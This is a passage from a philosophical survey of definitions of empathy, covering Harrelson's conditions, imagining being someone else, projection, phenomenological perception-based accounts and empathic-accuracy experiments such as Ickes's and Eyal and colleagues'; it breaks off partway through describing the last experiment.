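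Harrelson illustrates this with a parent who is nervous about her child's first day at school while the child is unconcerned. Her nervousness is based on things she knows and the child does not, such as how difficult life can get. He calls her response "surrogate" empathy, because her feeling substitutes for one the child lacks. The case would be different if she were worried about how the day might reflect on her own social standing. Harrelson argues that people are not identical to their state of mind at a given moment, so someone who empathises with them may also consider their history or what they are about to go through.

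Similarly, an adult may feel sad while watching a happy child who doesn't know he is seriously ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the proviso that the child would feel sad himself if he fully understood his situation. Without this proviso, the adult's sadness might express only her own view of the illness. It also means that the child may never have the feeling she shares. The schoolchild may become nervous by the time he reaches the classroom door, but the sick child may be too young ever to understand what is wrong with him.

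Hoffman's comparison between the two people's situations causes a problem when the situations are alike. Two patients waiting for biopsy results can probably empathise with each other rather well, but each one's fear fits her own situation as closely as the other's, so the criterion, read literally, excludes them both. Hoffman also wanted the observer to stay focused on the other person's feelings, which is odd in the case of the sick child, who is cheerful. Harrelson avoids this difficulty by focusing the empathiser's concern on the person rather than on the person's current feelings.

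Murphy, Lilienfeld and Algoe (2022) criticise what they call the "restrictive isomorphic matching" definition, which limits empathy to feeling the same emotion one perceives in someone else. They argue that it breaks with generations of research and clinical practice, and that it removes much of what makes empathy useful. Main (2022), in *Empathy as a Flexible and Fundamentally Interpersonal Phenomenon*, strongly agrees with their criticisms. A therapist who could only share her patient's fear or hopelessness would be of limited help, but a defender of matching can accept this and reply that the therapist needs other abilities besides empathy.

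### Harrelson's four conditions

Harrelson revises a dozen definitions of empathy in turn and arrives at one with four conditions. The nervous parent meets all four if it would be appropriate for her child to be nervous about school, she is nervous about it herself, she attributes this nervousness to the child, and she distinguishes facts about herself from facts about him.

The idea of appropriateness comes from Hoffman, but Harrelson ties it more closely to the individual. Whether a feeling is appropriate to someone depends on what is fairly stable about them, and the condition does not require the child to feel anything about school.

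Harrelson requires the empathiser to have the state herself. He begins by discussing feelings, but his final definition also covers representations, meaning ways of seeing or thinking about something. A chess player who works out how the board looks to her opponent could therefore meet this requirement. Elsewhere, Harrelson says that the empathiser adopts an affect that suits the other's situation. He does not make clear whether this is part of the definition, but if it is, the chess player does not qualify.

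Harrelson calls assigning the state to the child "indexing", and it replaces both the causal link in Sober and Wilson's account and the word "because" in Snow's. The remaining condition concerns the content of the state: the parent must keep facts about herself apart from facts about her son. If she was a shy child and he is not, she should not base how she imagines his day on her memories of hiding in the cloakroom.

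These conditions describe only one state, the empathiser's. Most of the earlier definitions treat empathy as a relation between two states, which raises the question of whether the two are alike. Harrelson's account does not require a second state for the empathiser's to match. (Zahavi and Stein also reject matching, but for different reasons.) Harrelson thinks the two-state picture encourages a fantasy of getting inside another person's head, as characters do in the film *Being John Malkovich* when they look out through the actor's eyes. A friend who sees a funeral from a bereaved mother's point of view considers the death as a misfortune in the context of that mother's life, without getting inside her head.

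Someone might object that brains do match at a lower level, as when babies cry at the sound of other babies crying, and that more elaborate kinds of empathy must therefore involve matching too. Harrelson replies that there is far too little evidence to generalize from crying babies to an adult considering what it is like to be a victim of racial aggression. He also thinks that most bullies mirror their victims' pain even as they laugh at it, so low-level matching is not enough to make someone empathic. He concedes that such mirroring might be necessary for the higher kinds of empathy. If it is, some sort of match remains a precondition of empathy, although not part of its definition.

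### Saying "I" for someone else

Indexing depends on what Harrelson calls virtual self-reference, the ability to use "I" to refer to someone other than oneself. Robert De Niro did this when he played Vito Corleone, and people do it in games and dreams. Gordon's suggestion that one can understand Mr Tees by imagining *being* Mr Tees relies on the same ability.

In 1973, Bernard Williams gave the standard example of imagining being someone else. To imagine being Napoleon, he wrote, is to imagine things such as the desolation at Austerlitz, seen by someone vaguely aware of his short stature and with his hand in his tunic. When Williams reports, "I imagined that I was Napoleon," it is unclear what "I" means, since he can hardly have imagined that an English philosopher and a French emperor were the same man. Velleman (1996), in *Self to Self*, argues that Williams need not have imagined anything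 about himself. In the imagined scene, Napoleon is the one looking at the battlefield, and Williams does not appear.

Velleman explains this with a map. Suppose you visit Austerlitz and find a map of the battlefield with the words "This map is here" and an arrow to a spot in one corner. "You are here" would serve the same purpose. The words help you line up the map, which has no centre, with the view from where you are standing, so that you can use one to interpret the other. They do not describe a hill or road that the mapmaker left out. Similarly, the words "I am Napoleon", spoken within the imagined scene, identify whose point of view the scene is drawn from, rather than describing a strange extra fact about Napoleon.

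An imagined scene has two subjects. The actual subject is the person imagining it, and what Velleman calls the notional subject is the person who sees and feels what is going on in the scene. He distinguishes imagining being someone from merely picturing a place. You could picture Austerlitz from the spot where Napoleon stood without thinking of anyone as standing there. To imagine being Napoleon, you must also think of him as standing there.

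Velleman says that the imaginer has to stipulate that Napoleon is the notional subject, by first thinking of him by name and then placing him at the centre of the scene. Memory needs no such stipulation, because a remembered view belongs to whoever originally saw it. Stipulation supplies the link to a particular person that the definitions of simulation lacked. Nothing tied Napoleon's image of a red apple to Angelina's experience, however closely the two resembled each other. But when Williams imagines Austerlitz, his own stipulation ties the scene to Napoleon, even if it looks nothing like what Napoleon saw.

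Philosophers still disagree about how to analyse reports like Williams's. Rouillé (2024), in *How Much of Your Self Do You Need to Imagine Being Someone*, says that imagining being someone else is relatively easy but that its logical form is controversial. Harrelson's account depends mostly on people being able to imagine this, rather than on how its logical form is analysed.

Harrelson also uses virtual self-reference against Coplan's demand that the empathiser have a clear sense of being a different person from the target. He takes her to mean that the empathiser must explicitly think, of an experience she is having, that it is the other person's and not hers, and he finds this close to a contradiction. Murphy and colleagues similarly call matching and self-other awareness "opposing concepts". That criticism seems too harsh, because an actor can speak as Corleone while knowing that he is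 an actor. But the actor does not need to keep telling himself so, and this is all that Harrelson's argument requires. Someone can distinguish self from other by how they use "I" and which facts they draw on, without explicitly thinking about the distinction.

### The instructor and the party

Harrelson's hardest case is set in a classroom. A student of colour describes how she first realised that other people saw her in terms of race. A classmate had withdrawn a party invitation because the classmate's parents did not want African American people in their house. The instructor, a middle-aged white man named Bob, tries to empathise with her.

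Bob cannot sensibly imagine that Bob, the middle-aged white man, is a young African American girl. He can imagine being *her*, with "I" referring to the student, and picture the invitation, its withdrawal and the reason for it as things that happen to "me". He has to leave out whatever belongs to his own life, such as the expectation that people will generally let him into their houses, and fill in the details from what he knows about her.

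Harrelson admits that Bob cannot do this completely, but insists that what Bob lacks is knowledge, and that nothing in logic or in the structure of the brain prevents him from empathising with her. Bob could learn by reading a good deal about racism and listening to many stories like hers, though Harrelson does not expect his experience to match the original even then. He also accepts that there are limits, since a bat, Thomas Nagel's famous example, is probably too different from us for anyone to imagine being one.

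The case is a good argument against requiring a match. Studies that Harrelson cites found weaker empathy across racial lines, but also found that deliberately taking the perspective of people in another group reduces prejudice. If a definition excluded Bob from the start, we could not describe what he gets better at as he learns. But reading teaches Bob mainly about racism in general. The student might have been furious where most of the books describe shame, or have felt worst about losing that particular friend. Bob needs to know about her as well as about people in her position, and Harrelson himself lists faulty generalisation among the ways empathy across groups can fail.

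### Accuracy about the person

An obvious objection is that Harrelson reintroduces the accuracy requirement he rejected. He denies that the important cases of empathy require accurate representation, but his last condition demands a sound understanding of the target, so Bob fails it if he badly misunderstands the student.

He can reply that these are different kinds of accuracy. Suppose a man is frightened on a train. A stranger opposite sees his face and becomes frightened too, but knows nothing else about him. His wife, sitting beside him, misreads his mood this morning, although after thirty years she knows exactly what he fears and why. The stranger matches his feeling more closely than his wife does, even though she understands him better. A theory of empathy can therefore require either the matching feeling or the understanding without requiring both.

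The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the word "appropriate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the adult's sadness as empathic only if the sick child would also be sad if he understood. This still requires a match, but with a feeling the child *would* have. The same seems true of the nervous parent. If her son is so easy-going that he would not worry even if he knew everything she knows about school, her nervousness is not appropriate to him, even if it is appropriate to the occasion.

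Matching a feeling that someone might have is a different requirement from matching one they actually have. Suppose a mother is nervous and her son is calm, but he would become nervous if he knew what she knows. Her nervousness matches the feeling he would have, but not the one he has. The two requirements also call for different evidence. You can check whether she matches his actual feeling by asking him how he feels. Checking the other match would mean telling him everything that worries her and seeing whether he became nervous, which she would be unlikely to allow.

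Some of Harrelson's cases do not depend only on what the target would feel, because he wants to include people who are in denial or who deceive themselves. For example, a woman might believe that she deserves her husband's contempt, and would not be angry whatever anyone told her. A friend might be angry on her behalf, and the anger seems appropriate in the sense that the woman *should* feel it. Harrelson allows for this when he writes that the empathiser may see the world as the other person "does or should do". But the friend then relies on her own judgement of what the husband's behaviour deserves. If she has misjudged the marriage, she may have attributed to the woman anger that is only her own.

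### Nervous as the child, or for him

Many people would say that the nervous parent sympathises, rather than empathises, with her child, and an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports them. A parent who is happy because her son is happy does not necessarily empathise with him, since she may be happy only because she wants him to be. To empathise, she would have to be happy about whatever he is happy about, such as his new bicycle. By the same reasoning, a parent who is nervous on the first day of school because she wants things to go well for her son is responding from her own point of view.

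Harrelson expects some readers to refuse to call the case empathy. He answers that they would still have to show that its cognitive structure differs from that of ordinary empathy, and he argues that it does not, because ordinary empathy doesn't require a matching representation either. This reply is not quite enough, because the parent's response also shares the lack of a match with sympathy, so that lack cannot show that the response is empathy.

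Indexing provides a better reply. The parent might picture the classroom from her son's height, with thirty unfamiliar faces turning to look at "me", and feel nervous. Or she might think of him from her own place at the school gate, and worry. In both cases she is nervous and attending to him, and he is calm. But on Harrelson's account she empathises only in the first case, because only then does she assign the nervousness to her son. Harrelson's description of the parent fits both cases, so he should say that such a parent *can* be empathising. That is enough to show that a match is unnecessary.

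Other accounts that drop matching have trouble with the same boundary. Bollen (2023), in *Towards a Clear and Fair Conceptualization of Empathy*, defines empathy as appropriately attending to differences and similarities between people's experiences. Her account requires neither matching feelings nor a motivation to help, and Bollen and Marshall (2024), in *Empathy vs. Compassion*, acknowledge that this left a conceptual gap. Marsh (2022) raises a related objection to the older definition favoured by Murphy and colleagues, which treats empathy as an unfolding process of imagining another person's consciousness as if one were that person. She warns that this definition may cover so many processes that researchers could hardly measure empathy or distinguish it from any socially sensitive interaction. Harrelson's account is less open to this criticism because it requires imagining something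 as another person, and someone can be tactful, kind and attentive without doing that.

### Projection

The most damaging objection is that if empathy doesn't require a match with the other person's state of mind, projection may count as empathy. On Velleman's explanation, the imaginer stipulates whom an imagined scene is about, so the scene can have the right subject however wrong everything else in it is. Williams imagined an inner monologue for Napoleon and said that it would depend on "whatever knowledge or illusions I possess about Napoleon". Someone who believes that Napoleon won at Waterloo can imagine being Napoleon in triumph there, and he is still imagining being Napoleon.

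Suppose Bob listens to the student and remembers the summer when his friends went fishing without him. He feels a little of the old hurt, imagines being her, and attributes that hurt to her. He is attending to her, his feeling concerns what happened to her, and he has indexed it to her. It would also be appropriate for her to feel hurt. Of Harrelson's four conditions, Bob fails only the one that requires him to keep the facts of his experience separate from the facts of hers, because he has treated being shut out of a house because of one's race as equivalent to missing a fishing trip.

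It is hard to say how strict that condition should be. Harrelson says that we can never know quite enough about other people, so a strict condition would mean that nobody ever empathises with anybody, while a lenient one would count Bob's fishing trip as empathy. Harrelson responds by making success a matter of degree, depending on how well one person understands the other. We could then say that indexing determines whom Bob is trying to empathise with, and his understanding of her determines how well he does it. This fits Marsh's own proposal to define empathy as an *attempted* representation or simulation of another's inner experience.

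Calling projection a poor attempt at empathy works for a listener who is trying, but it seems too generous to one who never adjusts to the other person. Suppose the student adds that what stayed with her was how politely her classmate's mother had explained the matter on the telephone. One listener changes what he is imagining, and his hurt turns into something colder. Another nods and goes on thinking about the fishing trip. Neither may feel what she felt, but only the first listener's feeling changes in response to what she says. This suggests that Harrelson's condition is better read as requiring that facts about the target shape the empathiser's state and be able to change it. This reading excludes stubborn projection without requiring the listener to know a great deal or to be right in the end.

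Bollen describes two opposite errors. "Proximism" is disregarding the differences between people's experiences, either by projecting one's own onto someone else or by appropriating theirs. "Distantism" is exaggerating the differences and overlooking what people share. Bob would be guilty of distantism if he decided that a white man could not understand any part of the student's story and stopped trying.

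Bollen's main example is autism. Autistic and non-autistic people may each find it hard to empathise with the other group, which researchers call the double empathy problem. Bollen argues that current definitions of empathy exaggerate the difficulty on the autistic side and excuse it on the non-autistic side. Projection helps explain how this could happen, since it tends to give right answers about people like oneself. Among mostly non-autistic people, an autistic person who projects will often be wrong where a non-autistic person doing the same is right. An experimenter who scored only their answers would credit the non-autistic person with empathy and report a deficit in the autistic person.

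## Arguments that empathy needs no simulation

An empathiser who copies another person's feeling or imagines being that person risks projection, because she works with her own feelings and ideas and assigns them to someone else. Edith Stein and Max Scheler, early phenomenologists who tried to describe experience carefully before explaining it, thought that empathy starts from the other person instead. Dan Zahavi is a leading defender of this view today.

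### Seeing that someone is angry

Zahavi, in *Simulation, projection and empathy*, extends the chess example. While the player is working out her opponent's next move, he sweeps the pieces off the board, his face contorted with anger. She may have had to imagine being in his position to predict the move, but she can see that he is furious without imagining anything.

Scheler described three ways of looking at a crying child. One person sees only a distortion of the facial muscles, a second sees distress but remains indifferent, and a third feels sorry for the child. Zahavi uses "empathy" for what the second person does, so a skilled interrogator or a sadist can empathise very well. Someone who sees that her neighbour is furious may then become furious or afraid herself, but she is reacting to anger she has already recognised, so her feeling can't explain how she recognised it.

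Perceiving something accurately does not require resembling it. As Zahavi remarks, a perception of a green triangle is neither green nor triangular. On his view, a person can likewise perceive someone else's anger without being angry.

Stein explained how someone can be aware of a feeling without having it. She called an experience "primordial" when a person has it first-hand. Someone who remembers last summer's joy does not have that joy first-hand, and may be gloomy while remembering it. Empathy resembles memory in this respect, except that the joy is happening now and belongs to another person. It differs from fantasy because the empathiser takes the joy to be real.

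If Stein is right, the problem of Napoleon and Angelina does not arise. Simulation theorists need a further step, such as Goldman's final judgement, to tie a simulated state to a particular person. On her view, an onlooker who sees anger in a face is already directed at a particular person. It is also not a defect that the onlooker does not feel the anger as its owner does. Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, argued that if one person had the same access to another's consciousness as to her own, the other would become part of her.

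If empathy depends on copying, there is also a limit to what anyone can learn through it. Throop and Zahavi, in *Dark and Bright Empathy*, point out that in Lipps's account an imitated expression can only revive a feeling the onlooker has had before, so she can find nothing new in the other person. Lipps accepted this, and wrote that the other individual is "made by myself out of myself". Petraschka and Werner, in *Empathy’s Role in Understanding Persons, Literature, and Art* (2024), raise a similar problem for Coplan's requirement that the empathiser feel the same kind of emotion as the other person. If people can learn what jealousy is like only by being jealous, someone who has never been jealous cannot empathise with a jealous friend. A defender of matching could accept this limit, but empathy would then fail people where they need it most, with those whose experience is unlike their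 own.

### The case against similarity

Zahavi, in *Empathy and direct social perception*, tests the similarity condition with two cases. In the first, a man sees that his friend is afraid and feels sad for him, which is sympathy. In the second, the friend is sad, and the man again feels sad for him. The two men now have similar feelings, and de Vignemont and Jacob's other conditions probably hold too, so their definition implies that the man is empathising. Zahavi finds it odd that the same concern should turn from sympathy into empathy merely because the friend's emotion has changed.

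Dullstein (2013), in *Direct perception and simulation*, answers that the two feelings are still not similar enough. The friend is sad about a bad exam, whereas the man is sad about his friend. To empathise, he would have to be sad about the exam. De Vignemont and Jacob do not state this restriction, though Dullstein thinks it fits their account. The restriction answers Zahavi's example but makes the match requirement considerably stricter, since a train passenger who sees a stranger weeping and has no idea why cannot meet it.

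Jacob himself loosens the requirement that the empathizer's state be similar to the other person's. He suggests that in Scheler's example of the bereaved parents, the child's death is part of the content of both the parents' grief and the friend's empathy, which makes the two states similar. Zahavi replies that the child's death would also be part of the content of pity for the parents. The requirement could then no longer separate empathy from sympathy, which was its purpose.

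His other counterexample is a person who sees someone's anger and becomes afraid. Her fear does not match the anger, she has not caught the anger, and she is hardly sorry for the angry person. Jacob's classification can therefore count her recognition of the anger only as ordinary mindreading, the same category as inferring that people are in pain because they have asked for aspirin. Zahavi is right that seeing anger in a face differs from inferring it. But Jacob could recognise two kinds of mindreading and still deny that either is empathy.

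Zahavi and Overgaard (2012), in *Empathy without isomorphism*, also argue that the matching account is circular, an objection that Dullstein reconstructs. De Vignemont holds that empathy helps people understand what others feel, yet the ascription condition seems to require that the empathiser already understand this. Dullstein replies that "understand" has two meanings here. A mother can notice that her son is in pain and then, by empathising, understand more fully what he is going through. This distinction removes the circularity but leaves open how she noticed his pain, which is what Zahavi most wants to explain.

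### Does direct perception lead to behaviourism?

Jacob doubts that people notice another person's feelings by perceiving them. He argues that if a grimace is merely an effect of disgust, seeing the grimace is not seeing the disgust, any more than seeing smoke is seeing fire. If the grimace *is* the disgust, people can see disgust, but the theory becomes a form of behaviourism, which reduces mental states to behaviour or dispositions to behave. Jacob adds that onlookers often need context to tell an expression of disgust from one of pain, so their access to the feeling can't be direct.

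Zahavi thinks that awareness can be both direct and dependent on context. For him, an onlooker is directly aware of someone's joy if she is aware of the joy itself, without first attending to something else and moving from that to the joy. Seeing that a woman has torn up a letter and concluding that she is upset would be indirect. A connoisseur's training lets her detect flavours in a 1982 Château Margaux that a novice misses, but her acquaintance with the wine is still direct.

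On behaviourism, Zahavi rejects both of Jacob's alternatives. He agrees that there is more to a mind than behaviour reveals, but denies that a smile or an embrace is a bare movement to which onlookers add a meaning. He regards actors who smile without joy and stoics who hide their pain as exceptions. Søren Overgaard suggests that real and feigned anger are different kinds of process, even if an outsider could not tell the movements apart, because only the genuinely angry person is responding to the world as infuriating.

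Zahavi's answer shows that he is not a behaviourist, but leaves it somewhat unclear how a smile relates to joy. One possibility is that the smile is part of the joy, and people see the joy by seeing the smile, as they see a house by seeing its front. A part is neither the whole nor merely an effect of it, so this would avoid both of Jacob's alternatives. In *How emotions are perceived*, García Rodríguez (2021) makes the bolder claim that people have direct and *complete* perceptual access to others' emotions, including what they feel like. He compares this to seeing a pattern as a whole, and he too denies that it entails behaviourism. Zahavi is more cautious and grants that other people can be very hard to figure out.

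A simulation theorist could accept all this and still say that perceiving anger relies on a simulation the perceiver is unaware of. Krueger and Overgaard's claim that people often detect emotions by perception alone rules out only *conscious* simulation. Zahavi objects that emotions are defined partly by how they feel and how people show them, so a brain process that supports both being angry and recognising anger is not itself anger. The onlooker therefore has no anger of their own to match the other person's. The theorist may still call the process a simulation because it reuses a mechanism, but this would not show that the onlooker feels what the angry person feels.

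### Stein's second step

Dullstein argues that de Vignemont and Jacob's account is compatible with Zahavi's, because the two sides use "empathy" for different achievements. Dullstein draws on Stein, who divided empathy into three steps. Suppose a friend, beaming, tells Stein that he has passed an examination. She first notices his joy. She then shifts her attention from his face to the object of his joy, the result and what makes it joyful. Finally, she turns back to his joy and understands it better. Zahavi is mainly interested in the first step, and de Vignemont and Jacob in something like the second.

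Scholars dispute whether the second step involves a match. Dullstein thinks Stein accepts the similarity condition there to some extent. Vendrell Ferran reads Stein as requiring only that the empathiser feel something alongside the other person, which need not be the same feeling or even a similar one. Stein herself was happy about her friend's examination result, but a classmate who had failed the same examination could feel wretched and still follow the friend's joy to its object and see why the result was wonderful for him. The classmate would attend to the same thing as the friend, and perhaps see it as he does, without feeling his joy first-hand.

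Stein also held that empathy often stops after the first step. So even on Dullstein's reading, people can empathise without a match, which belongs to a fuller kind of empathy. De Vignemont and Jacob's account overlaps with Stein's, but they would not call the first step empathy.

Dullstein points out two further differences between Stein's account and de Vignemont and Jacob's. For Stein, the empathiser must perceive the other person, and continued perception can confirm or correct what she has understood. De Vignemont and Jacob deliberately leave open how the empathiser finds out about the target's state, so imagination could continue for some time without new information. Stein also considered empathy less active than imagination, since the other person's experience guides it.

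### Openness to difference

Ratcliffe, in *Empathy without Simulation*, agrees with the phenomenologists that empathy does not require copying another person's experience, but argues that perceiving it is not enough. A pedestrian can see what a stranger's expression means and still brush past her with complete indifference. His own account draws on descriptions by psychiatrists and therapists, who often have to understand experiences quite unlike their own.

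People normally assume that others share their world, including what buses are for and why one pays in shops. Ratcliffe thinks empathy begins when someone suspends part of this assumption and becomes open to the possibility that another person's experience is different. A clinician may stop assuming that a psychiatric patient experiences time or other people as the clinician does, and can then explore the differences by listening, asking and suggesting. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist whom Ratcliffe discusses, calls empathy an "adverb" because it is a way of doing the work, not an extra task.

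For Ratcliffe, the empathiser must attend to the other person. Two friends discussing the exhibits in a museum are engaged with each other, and each may change how the other sees the place, but he does not count this as empathy because their attention is on the exhibits. Addressing someone as "you" is not enough either, since a passenger who thanks a member of the flight crew would have thanked anyone in the same uniform. This is a demanding form of the relation requirement, because it has to matter to the empathiser who the other person is.

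One of Ratcliffe's arguments that simulation is unnecessary concerns patients, described by Karl Jaspers, to whom other people seem dead, as if they had only an outside. A clinician who reproduced this experience in herself would temporarily lose her sense of the patient as a person, and so could not empathise with him. If she left out that loss, she would leave out what she wanted to understand. The argument works against simulating and empathising at the same time, but a clinician who had once been in such a state might recall it briefly and then return to the patient better informed. Ratcliffe allows that simulation can help in this way.

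Another of his arguments comes from Peter Goldie. Some moods and character traits shape a person's experience only because he does not notice them. For example, a man's irritability might make everyone around him seem incompetent. An empathiser who knows that he is irritable cannot reproduce his experience, because the incompetence will look to her like an effect of his mood. If she doesn't know, she has no reason to include the irritability in her simulation. Either way, she cannot fully take up his point of view, although she may understand him quite well.

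Simulation is not sufficient either. A woman who lost a parent years ago might tell a man who has just lost one that she knows exactly how he feels. She may be vividly reliving her own grief, and it may be much like his, yet he may feel that she has not understood him at all. Ratcliffe attributes this to her treating his loss as one more case of losing a parent, or putting her own grief in place of his.

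His most surprising claim is that recognising a difference can be enough for empathy, even if the empathiser never learns what the other experience is like. As evidence, he cites clinical reports that patients can feel quite moved when an interviewer merely asks about very unusual experiences. These reports show that the patients felt understood, but an interviewer reading the same questions from a questionnaire might produce the same relief while thinking about something else. The patient's response is therefore not very reliable evidence that the interviewer empathised.

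Recognising that a patient is unlike her can also lead a clinician to give up on understanding him, a mistake that Bollen calls distantism. Openness differs from distantism because it involves a readiness to find out more. Ratcliffe's account of empathy with absent and historical people also depends on this readiness, since he says that someone who empathises with them would have explored their experience if she had been able to.

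### Does exploration aim at accuracy?

Ratcliffe does not think that accuracy is enough for empathy. A therapist who works out exactly what a patient is feeling, and rushes to tell him, can leave him feeling misunderstood and disrupt the conversation. A person who projects her own experience onto someone else, adjusts it, and gets reasonably close to what he feels has not empathised either, unless she also has the right attitude to him.

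Exploration would be hard to explain, though, if accuracy did not matter. A therapist tests and revises her understanding of a patient because it may be wrong. Ratcliffe himself says that understanding is more likely to be vague or inaccurate when the other person does not take part, and he treats this as a shortcoming. Exploration therefore aims at accuracy, although people can empathise before they achieve it.

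Empathy does not aim to match the other person's experience. Carl Rogers, a founder of modern psychotherapy, wrote that a therapist can put into words meanings of which the client is "scarcely aware". If she sees that a client's anger at his brother is partly shame, her understanding differs from his experience and may be accurate for that reason. Telling him so may also change what he feels, so that an hour later he is more ashamed than angry. Accuracy then has to mean being right about him at a particular time, and his own report at that time may not be the best standard.

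Simulation theorists might suspect that the therapist reaches this understanding by imagining the client's experience. Ratcliffe thinks she relies largely on narrative, fitting the anger into a story of the client's life that they put together. In *Empathy, simulation and narrative*, Gallagher also prefers narrative. He argues that deliberate simulation doesn't deal adequately with the diversity of people or with how a simulation gets started. Both problems concern information, which a story can supply. But someone who has heard the story may then imagine living through it, so an appeal to narrative does not rule out simulation.

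### Landscapes and buildings

Exploration needs a person to learn about, but Lipps held that people also empathise with nature and other inanimate things. No copy of their feelings could be accurate, because they have none. Imagining oneself in the situation of a cheerful hillside would at best show how a person might feel about being a hill. Vendrell Ferran notes that present-day simulation theory has neglected these cases, and critics have argued that it cannot explain them.

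Gregory Currie's essay "Empathy for Objects" appeals instead to unconscious simulation. On this kind of view, someone looking at a squat column under a heavy roof might undergo some of the bodily processes involved in bearing a weight. This is plausible, but the view would also count responses that aren't empathy. For example, seeing a door handle may prepare the hand to grasp it, though nobody empathises with the handle.

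A perceptual account seems better able to explain why people feel empathy towards humanlike robots that they know have no feelings, because people can see a thing as sad without believing that it is. *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids* develops such an account from Lipps's ideas. Zahavi and Stein cannot simply adopt it, because they hold that empathy presents another's experience, and these robots have no experiences. By their standard, a person who responds to a robot in this way has at most an illusion of empathy.

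A person who is not cheerful can still see that a landscape is cheerful. Moritz Geiger, a phenomenologist close to Lipps, used this point in 1911 to reject the obvious reply from simulation theory, that people who find a landscape cheerful are projecting their own mood onto it. He also denied that a landscape expresses a feeling as a face does. In his view, cheerfulness is a property of the landscape, much as intensity is a property of a colour, and merely shares a name with the feeling. An onlooker may become so absorbed that she "becomes one" with this atmosphere and feels cheerful too, which Geiger calls the empathic attitude.

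If Geiger is right, such experiences are not projection, but they also differ from empathy with people. The onlooker's mood is in tune with the landscape without matching anyone's feeling. She attributes no experience to the landscape, and she becomes one with it instead of keeping self and other apart. Defenders of the match requirement can therefore deny that landscapes are counterexamples. The relation requirement must be stated more carefully, because she is attending to a particular thing and her feeling concerns it. Enjoying a view would count as empathy unless the target must be an individual who has a mind, or whom the empathiser represents as having one.

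### Fictional characters

Anna Karenina has a mind only in Tolstoy's novel, but readers represent her as despairing. Dullstein thinks de Vignemont and Jacob can allow empathy with her, since they let people empathise with someone they have only been told about. But they also require the other person's feeling to cause the empathiser's, and Anna's despair never existed, so Tolstoy's sentences must have caused the reader's. Stein's account excludes the case more clearly, because the reader does not perceive Anna or take her despair to be real.

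Readers can be right or wrong about Anna Karenina even though she is fictional. Someone who thinks she is merely bored on the railway platform has misread the book. The match requirement concerns the target's *actual* state, so it would rule out empathy with any fictional character, but a defender could reword it to require a match with the state the story gives the character. The relation requirement needs less revision. A reader's sorrow can be about Anna rather than unhappy women in general, as long as a feeling can be about someone who does not exist.

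Voigtländer, another member of Lipps's circle, described a case without even a story. She argued that people can feel their way into the image they suppose others have of them, which Vendrell Ferran interprets as adopting the perspective of a hypothetical observer. A woman who imagines that people find her ugly may feel diminished, even though nobody has thought about her looks. If the observer represents her colleagues, she is mistaken about them and could find this out by asking. If it represents nobody in particular, there is nobody for her to be right or wrong about, or to empathise with.

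## Behavioural experiments on accuracy and attachment

A woman who imagines what people in general think of her looks can't check her guess against any particular person's thoughts. Psychologists who study empathic accuracy ask particular people to report their own thoughts and feelings, then compare those reports with other people's guesses. Other psychologists have tried to make people care about one particular individual, sometimes a cartoon character, which has no feelings to guess. Accuracy scores bear on the match requirement less directly than they seem to, and the same is true of attachment experiments and the relation requirement.

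### Scoring a guess

William Ickes and his colleagues introduced the best-known method of measuring empathic accuracy in 1990. Two people talk while a camera films them. Afterwards one of them watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down. The other person watches the same recording, which the experimenter stops at those moments, and writes down what he thinks she was thinking or feeling. Judges give each guess two points if it has essentially the same content as her entry, one if it is similar and none if it is different. If she wrote that she was wondering whether she was boring him, "she thought I wasn't interested" would probably earn two points and "she felt awkward" one. His empathic accuracy is his total as a percentage of the maximum.

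Strangers typically score around 20 per cent on this test, and close friends and married couples around 30 to 35 per cent. Stinson and Ickes compared male friends with male strangers in 1992 and attributed the friends' advantage largely to what they knew about each other's lives. A friend might know, for example, why a man goes quiet when someone mentions Denver.

Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner used a different method in 2008. A speaker describes an emotional event from her own life on camera, then watches the recording and rates, moment by moment, how positive or negative she felt. A listener also watches it and rates how he thinks she felt. His accuracy is the correlation between their ratings, so it is high if his ratings rise and fall when hers do. A listener who follows every change in her mood but thinks she is mildly pleased when she is ecstatic can still get a perfect score. He would score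 worse with other researchers' method, which measures the average gap between their ratings.

All these methods score the listener's judgement, not his feelings. They show whether he shares the speaker's feelings only if he bases his judgement on his own. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner used a questionnaire to ask listeners how readily they shared other people's emotions. Those who said they did so readily were no more accurate in general, but they were more accurate about speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive. This makes sense, since a listener can hardly catch a feeling that the speaker doesn't show. But the questionnaire measured how listeners see themselves, not whether they shared the feelings of the speakers they were judging. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues describe self-reported empathy as at best a mediocre predictor of empathic accuracy.

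Sharing a feeling could also mislead the listener. Zaki and Ochsner point out in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Sharing and Understanding Others' Emotions* that people who rely on their own states will misjudge the other person when that person feels something different or is hiding what they feel.

### Imagining and asking

Simulation theory suggests that people can judge others more accurately by imagining being them. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described some tests of this advice to 336 people, and about two thirds predicted that it would work. Eyal and colleagues had also expected it to work, and they ran 25 experiments partly because they kept looking for a situation in which it improved accuracy.

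In the first fifteen of the 25 experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short videos, for instance by naming the emotion in a face or posture or saying whether a smile was genuine. The experimenters told some of them to put themselves in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person", and gave a control group no such instruction. Across the 1,103 people in these two conditions, those who imagined being the other person tried harder and took longer, but were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine experiments, 825 people in the corresponding conditions predicted the opinions and tastes of a romantic partner or of someone they had just met. Imagining being the other person did not help there either. Over all 25 experiments, the effect on accuracy was −0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.32 to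 −0.13). Results varied between experiments, and in one of them imagining improved accuracy, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction doesn't reliably help.

The instruction did change how people thought. In one task, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who imagined being Vicki thought it less likely that she would look in the red container first, so they were better at setting aside what they knew and she didn't, which simulation theory calls quarantine. But to predict someone's opinion of a film or a joke, people also have to replace their own view with another, and the views they chose were no more accurate.

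Eyal and colleagues also told some participants to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as they did. These participants projected more but were not significantly less accurate than the control group. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study of married couples, in which people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had given their own. Projection can therefore produce accurate predictions when the two people are alike.

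The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly, in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with twenty statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others first spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

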